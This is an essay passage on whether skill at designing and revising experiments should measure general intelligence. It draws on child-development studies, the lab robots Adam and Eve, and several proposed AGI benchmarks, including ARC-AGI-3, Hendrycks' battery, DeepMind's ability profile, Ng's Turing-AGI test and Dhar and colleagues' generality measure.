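Cook and colleagues showed a box to 60 preschoolers, whose average age was about four and a half. Certain beads seemed to make the box light up and play music when they touched it, but an experimenter controlled it with a hidden switch. The children first watched her try four beads, one at a time. A third of the children saw all four beads work, and the rest saw only two work.

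The experimenter then brought out two new pairs of beads. One pair could be snapped apart, and the other was glued together. She put each pair on the machine, and it lit up both times. She said, "I wonder what makes the machine go?" and left the child to play for a minute.

Children who had seen every bead work had little left to find out. For the others, the first bead, the second bead or both might have set off the machine. If such a child gave each bead an even chance of working, these three possibilities would be equally likely and the uncertainty would be 1.58 bits. Putting the joined pair back on the machine has an expected information gain of zero. Pulling the beads apart and trying one has an expected gain of 0.92 bits, and trying the second removes any remaining uncertainty.

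In a second experiment, 40 other children got only the glued pair, so they couldn't separate the beads.

| Children who tested both beads separately | Had seen every bead work | Had seen half the beads work |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with a pair that came apart | 1 of 20 | 19 of 40 |
| Second experiment, with only a glued pair | 1 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The children in the second experiment turned the pair on end so that one bead touched the machine at a time. Nobody had shown them this, and the researchers hadn't thought of it until some children did it in a pilot study.

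In the first experiment, children in every group tried about four different kinds of activity on average, but the groups differed in whether they ran the informative test. This is good evidence that the children ran it to learn something, rather than finding it by luck because uncertainty made them play more.

Cook and colleagues caution that children may have needed to compare the new demonstration with the earlier one to realise that separating the beads would help. They expect this ability to fail easily when there are more variables or when children have strong beliefs about the subject, and they presume that applying it to any problem takes scientific training.

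The experiment helps defend premise 2, because it suggests that people can experiment before anyone teaches them how. But more than half of the uncertain children never ran the test, and nobody would conclude that those children lacked general intelligence. A minute of free play shows a child's readiness to experiment, which Wason distinguished from the capacity to do so. A test should therefore give solvers a reason to experiment before it counts their failure to do so against them.

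### When adults do worse

Adults sometimes experiment less effectively than preschoolers. In a study that Gopnik describes, people chose which blocks to place on a machine, knowing that some earned a reward and others brought a penalty. Black striped blocks brought a penalty, while white striped and black spotted blocks earned rewards. After one penalty, adults tended to conclude that a single feature, such as being black, had caused it, and they avoided every block with that feature. Those who avoided black blocks never saw the black spotted ones earn rewards, so they never corrected their mistake. The preschoolers kept trying all kinds of blocks and learned the rule.

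In another study, the machine responded to single blocks for some people and only to combinations for others. Children and adults both started by expecting single blocks to work. After seeing evidence that only combinations worked, the children were substantially better than the adults at applying that rule to new blocks.

Gopnik sees two sets of abilities that trade off against each other, one for exploring and one for using what was learned earlier. Children are free to explore because adults feed and protect them. Adults are better at planning and focused attention, which help them use what they have learned. She notes that adults nearly always do better than children on laboratory tasks, and that these studies are exceptions. Equating general intelligence with broad exploration would mean calling the four-year-olds in these studies more intelligent than the adults.

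Defenders of the argument can accept all this, since exploring is only one part of the experimental cycle. A test like ARC-AGI-3, which deducts credit for wasted actions, would give a lower score to a child who kept trying everything after the rule was clear. But the test maker chooses how much credit to deduct for each extra action, and so also decides how much to value childlike exploration.

### Adam and Eve

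A system can be skilled at experiment without having general intelligence, even if general intelligence requires that skill. In 2009 the computer scientist Ross King and colleagues in Britain described Adam, a robot that investigated yeast. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes but didn't know which genes carried the instructions for making them. Adam proposed candidates by finding yeast genes that resembled the known genes for the same enzymes in other organisms. It then grew yeast strains that lacked a candidate gene, supplied different nutrients, measured the growth and worked out whether the results supported the hypothesis. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and the researchers confirmed its conclusions with their own experiments.

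An earlier version of the system, from 2004, also chose its experiments well, reaching its conclusions at about a third of the cost of always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth of the cost of choosing at random. Adam's successor, Eve, searches for drugs against tropical diseases. It tests some compounds, forms a hypothesis about which chemical structures are effective, and uses it to choose the next compounds to test.

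Unlike DENDRAL, these robots did the laboratory work themselves, so they completed the cycle. But neither could have worked out the rules of a children's game. Adam's hypotheses all took the form "this gene encodes that enzyme", which people had chosen.

The best reply is that conclusion 5 applies only to tests that are new to the system. Adam's designers built it to study yeast, and it would have scored zero on ARC-AGI-3. Adam is then like Deep Blue, which did well only at what its makers prepared it for. The reply is sound, but it means that a test must cover more than one field, because a narrow system may happen to suit any single field, even an unfamiliar one.

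### How many fields, and which ones?

A system that can run the experimental cycle in only half of all fields has a 50 per cent chance of passing in one field chosen at random, about a 3 per cent chance of passing in all five of five fields, and less than a 0.1 per cent chance of passing in all ten of ten. A test would therefore need fairly few fields, provided that the tester draws them at random after the developers have finished the system.

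Nobody has a list of all fields to draw from, and tests tend to use fields that resemble one another. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are all deterministic and take place on a coloured grid, so they may count as only one or two fields. The eight domains that Ríos-García and colleagues used lean heavily towards chemistry and materials. Burnell and colleagues recommend varying the structure and format of tasks because the quirks of a single format can raise or lower scores.

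Results from Gopnik's laboratory suggest that a test's subject matter needs to vary too. The researchers compared how likely people of different ages were to infer two unlikely explanations. One was that a machine needed a combination of blocks, and the other was that people approached a trampoline because it was safe, when most adults would have assumed that they were brave. Teenagers were much less likely than younger children to infer the unlikely rule about the machine, but more likely than schoolchildren or adults to infer the unlikely explanation of behaviour. A test with only physical puzzles would not have shown this strength.

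A good test would therefore need some worlds where chance affects the results, some where evidence takes a lot of time or resources to gather, and some where the test-taker must understand another mind. The games Ying and colleagues propose would cover the last of these.

### One ability or several?

Conclusion 5 also assumes that a single test can measure the cycle. Such a test works best if people and machines that are good at one stage are usually good at the others.

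Research on children suggests that the stages of experimentation can develop separately. *Developmental Trajectories in Diagnostic Reasoning* reports that recognising confounded data, in which two possible causes occur together, develops independently of choosing a test that would tell the causes apart. It describes an earlier experiment in which children saw two interlocking gears spin. Either both gears worked, or gear A worked and was pushing a broken gear B. Testing gear B alone would show which was true, but testing gear A alone would not, because it would spin in both cases. Children aged four to six tended to choose informative tests in experiments like this one.

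Interpreting an experiment's results may be easier than planning the experiment. *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* summarises a study by Gopnik and colleagues in which children aged two to four saw object A activate a machine by itself, object B fail to activate it, and then both together activate it twice. The children correctly said that only A had the power to activate the machine.

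AI models can also be better at one part of an investigation than another. Gogleva and colleagues' agents often ran a decisive experiment and then named the wrong fault. Sin and colleagues' models learned to wait longer without choosing better actions. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ding and Li in which language models could extend known results in small steps but consistently failed to notice anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis.

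There is also evidence of a common factor. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which many abilities of AI systems rose with the amount of computing used in initial training. A large model may therefore be better than a small one at every stage of the cycle, even if its own skill varies widely between stages. On-the-spot reasoning predicts people's results on other mental tests well, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it may not do so for AI.

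Defenders of the argument can accept that the cycle of testing and revising hypotheses involves several abilities. A driving test covers steering, braking and judgement, and is useful even though some people are good at only two of them. But the comparison suggests that examiners should score each stage separately and also check that the solver can combine them. Otherwise an agent that tests hypotheses well but revises them badly could get the same score as one with the opposite strengths.

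### Testing a community

Scientists rely on others to catch their mistakes. Bisht and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, argue that an AI scientist should be compared with science as a whole, which has peer review, replication and consequences for being wrong. On this view, testing an agent alone may measure the wrong thing.

If the 29 students in Wason's experiment had pooled their triples, the successful students' results would have refuted "up in twos" for everybody. The group could then have found the rule even if most of its members had kept testing badly.

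A community's norms can make good use of members who experiment well, but can't replace those members. In the example above, pooling would have helped only because a few students had proposed triples that broke the favoured rule, and because the others could presumably have understood the results.

The members also have to differ. Bisht and colleagues, whose 12 models converged on similar hypotheses, scored the hypotheses' similarity in meaning, with 1 the most alike. When the models proposed ways to extend papers on AI and materials, repeated answers from one model averaged 0.72, and answers from different companies' models averaged 0.64. By another measure, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6. A crowd of AI agents may therefore correct its members less than a crowd of people would.

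Testers could still evaluate a team of AI agents. Burnell and colleagues think testers should evaluate a whole AI system, including its built-in tools, and the same reasoning could apply to agents that check one another's work. The fair human comparison would then be a research group.

### The ten-part battery

Several other proposals for measuring general intelligence give experiment a smaller place. Hendrycks and colleagues based theirs on a theory that psychologists developed from more than a century of research on mental tests. On-the-spot reasoning, the component closest to hypothesis testing, is worth 10 of the 100 points:

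| Part of on-the-spot reasoning | Points available | GPT-5's score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | 2 |
| Understanding other minds | 2 | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | 0 |

Raven's matrices, which are static, test induction. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards that differ in colour, shape and number, tests adaptation. The examiner says only whether each choice is right or wrong. Once the person has found the sorting rule, the examiner changes it without warning. A system must make fewer than 15 errors to earn the point.

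This is a small version of the whole experimental cycle, including revision, but a system that failed it could still score 99.

The case for the battery is that it broadly covers abilities a game with hidden rules barely tests, including knowledge, memory, hearing and speed. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the components equally because they don't claim to know which matter most for AI. They admit the total can mislead. A system with 90 points and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the separate scores. Defenders of experiment can make the same point about revision, since a system that couldn't revise its hypotheses would struggle in many kinds of work.

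### DeepMind's ten abilities

Burnell and colleagues, who include Shane Legg, also divide general intelligence into ten abilities, but they don't add up the scores. Testers would give a system private tasks for each ability and compare its scores with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The result would be a profile in which a system might score higher than 80 per cent of people in memory but only 30 per cent in planning. A score below the human median in any ability would indicate a significant weakness.

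The skills used in hypothesis testing fall under several parts of this scheme. Finding the best explanation for a set of observations counts as reasoning, and noticing one's own errors counts as metacognition, or knowledge of one's own thinking. Switching between ways of thinking is an executive function. "Knowledge discovery", which covers new hypotheses and experiments, is one of five kinds of problem solving.

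DeepMind also announced a $200,000 contest for new tests. According to *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), it covered the five abilities with the largest gaps in existing tests, and problem solving wasn't among them. The full paper cites Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written by experts, as one of the useful benchmarks that already exist for problem solving. Anyone who cares about experiment could fairly object that such an exam leaves knowledge discovery almost untested.

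Comparing a system with typical adults also sets a low standard for skill at experiment. If most adults would miss Wason's rule at first, a system could beat the median and still be a poor experimenter. But the profile is useful to both sides of the debate. With enough systems and good tests of each ability, researchers could check whether systems that experiment well also do well on the other abilities. Conclusion 5 depends on this, and nobody can settle it by argument.

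### A judge with a secret job

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes testing systems on work. In his Turing-AGI Test, a judge designs several days of tasks and doesn't reveal them in advance. The system gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software. It might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback as it goes. It passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

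Ng argues that developers tune their models to any published test, at least indirectly, and that a fixed test covers only a small part of intelligence. A test in which a judge can invent any job is harder to prepare for, and it also matches what he thinks the public means by AGI. He would welcome a contest that every system failed, because it would deflate exaggerated claims.

The judge in Ng's test decides whether it involves any experiments. A call-centre trainee mostly follows instructions, but a judge could ask the system to find out why customers keep abandoning a website, which would require hypotheses and trials. If judges chose different jobs, their results would be hard to compare, and passing once would be little evidence that a system could do a wide range of work. Someone who favours experiment as a measure of general intelligence could adopt Ng's format and require that at least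 one task have no training manual.

### Dropping the word "intelligence"

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop trying to measure intelligence. They argue that researchers have never agreed on what it is, and that models' scores on ARC don't track how people rate the models' answers or how the models do on practical tasks. They would measure generality, which they define as a model's average performance over a range of tasks:

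E(M) = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is how well model M does on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q says how likely each task is to come up. Nothing in the formula requires a hidden quality called intelligence. Since two models can have the same average but fail on very different tasks, Dhar and colleagues also arrange tasks by difficulty, h, and measure how widely a model's successes are spread:

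S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² · ψ(h) dh

The success rate at difficulty h is ψ(h), and h̄ is the average difficulty of the model's successes. One measure of the model's generality is 1/S, so a model that succeeds on tasks up to some difficulty and fails on harder ones scores better than a model whose successes are scattered across difficulties.

This second measure can't be used alone, because it makes sense only for comparing models of similar ability. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another solves every task up to difficulty 4. Under the formula, the weaker model's generality score is eight times the stronger model's.

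Under this proposal, hypothesis testing counts only as far as the tasks in Q call for it, which is fair to systems that handle those tasks in some other way. The results then depend heavily on who chooses Q, just as the ranking of agents on Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the choice of reference computer.

Dhar and colleagues answer that testing on more tasks gives a stronger guarantee about future ones. By their theorem, the margin of error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so it would be about ten times smaller with 100 tasks than with one. But the guarantee covers only new tasks drawn from the same range as those tested. Defenders of experiment care most about tasks outside that range, where a good average on familiar tasks may not carry over and a system may have to find out for itself how things work.
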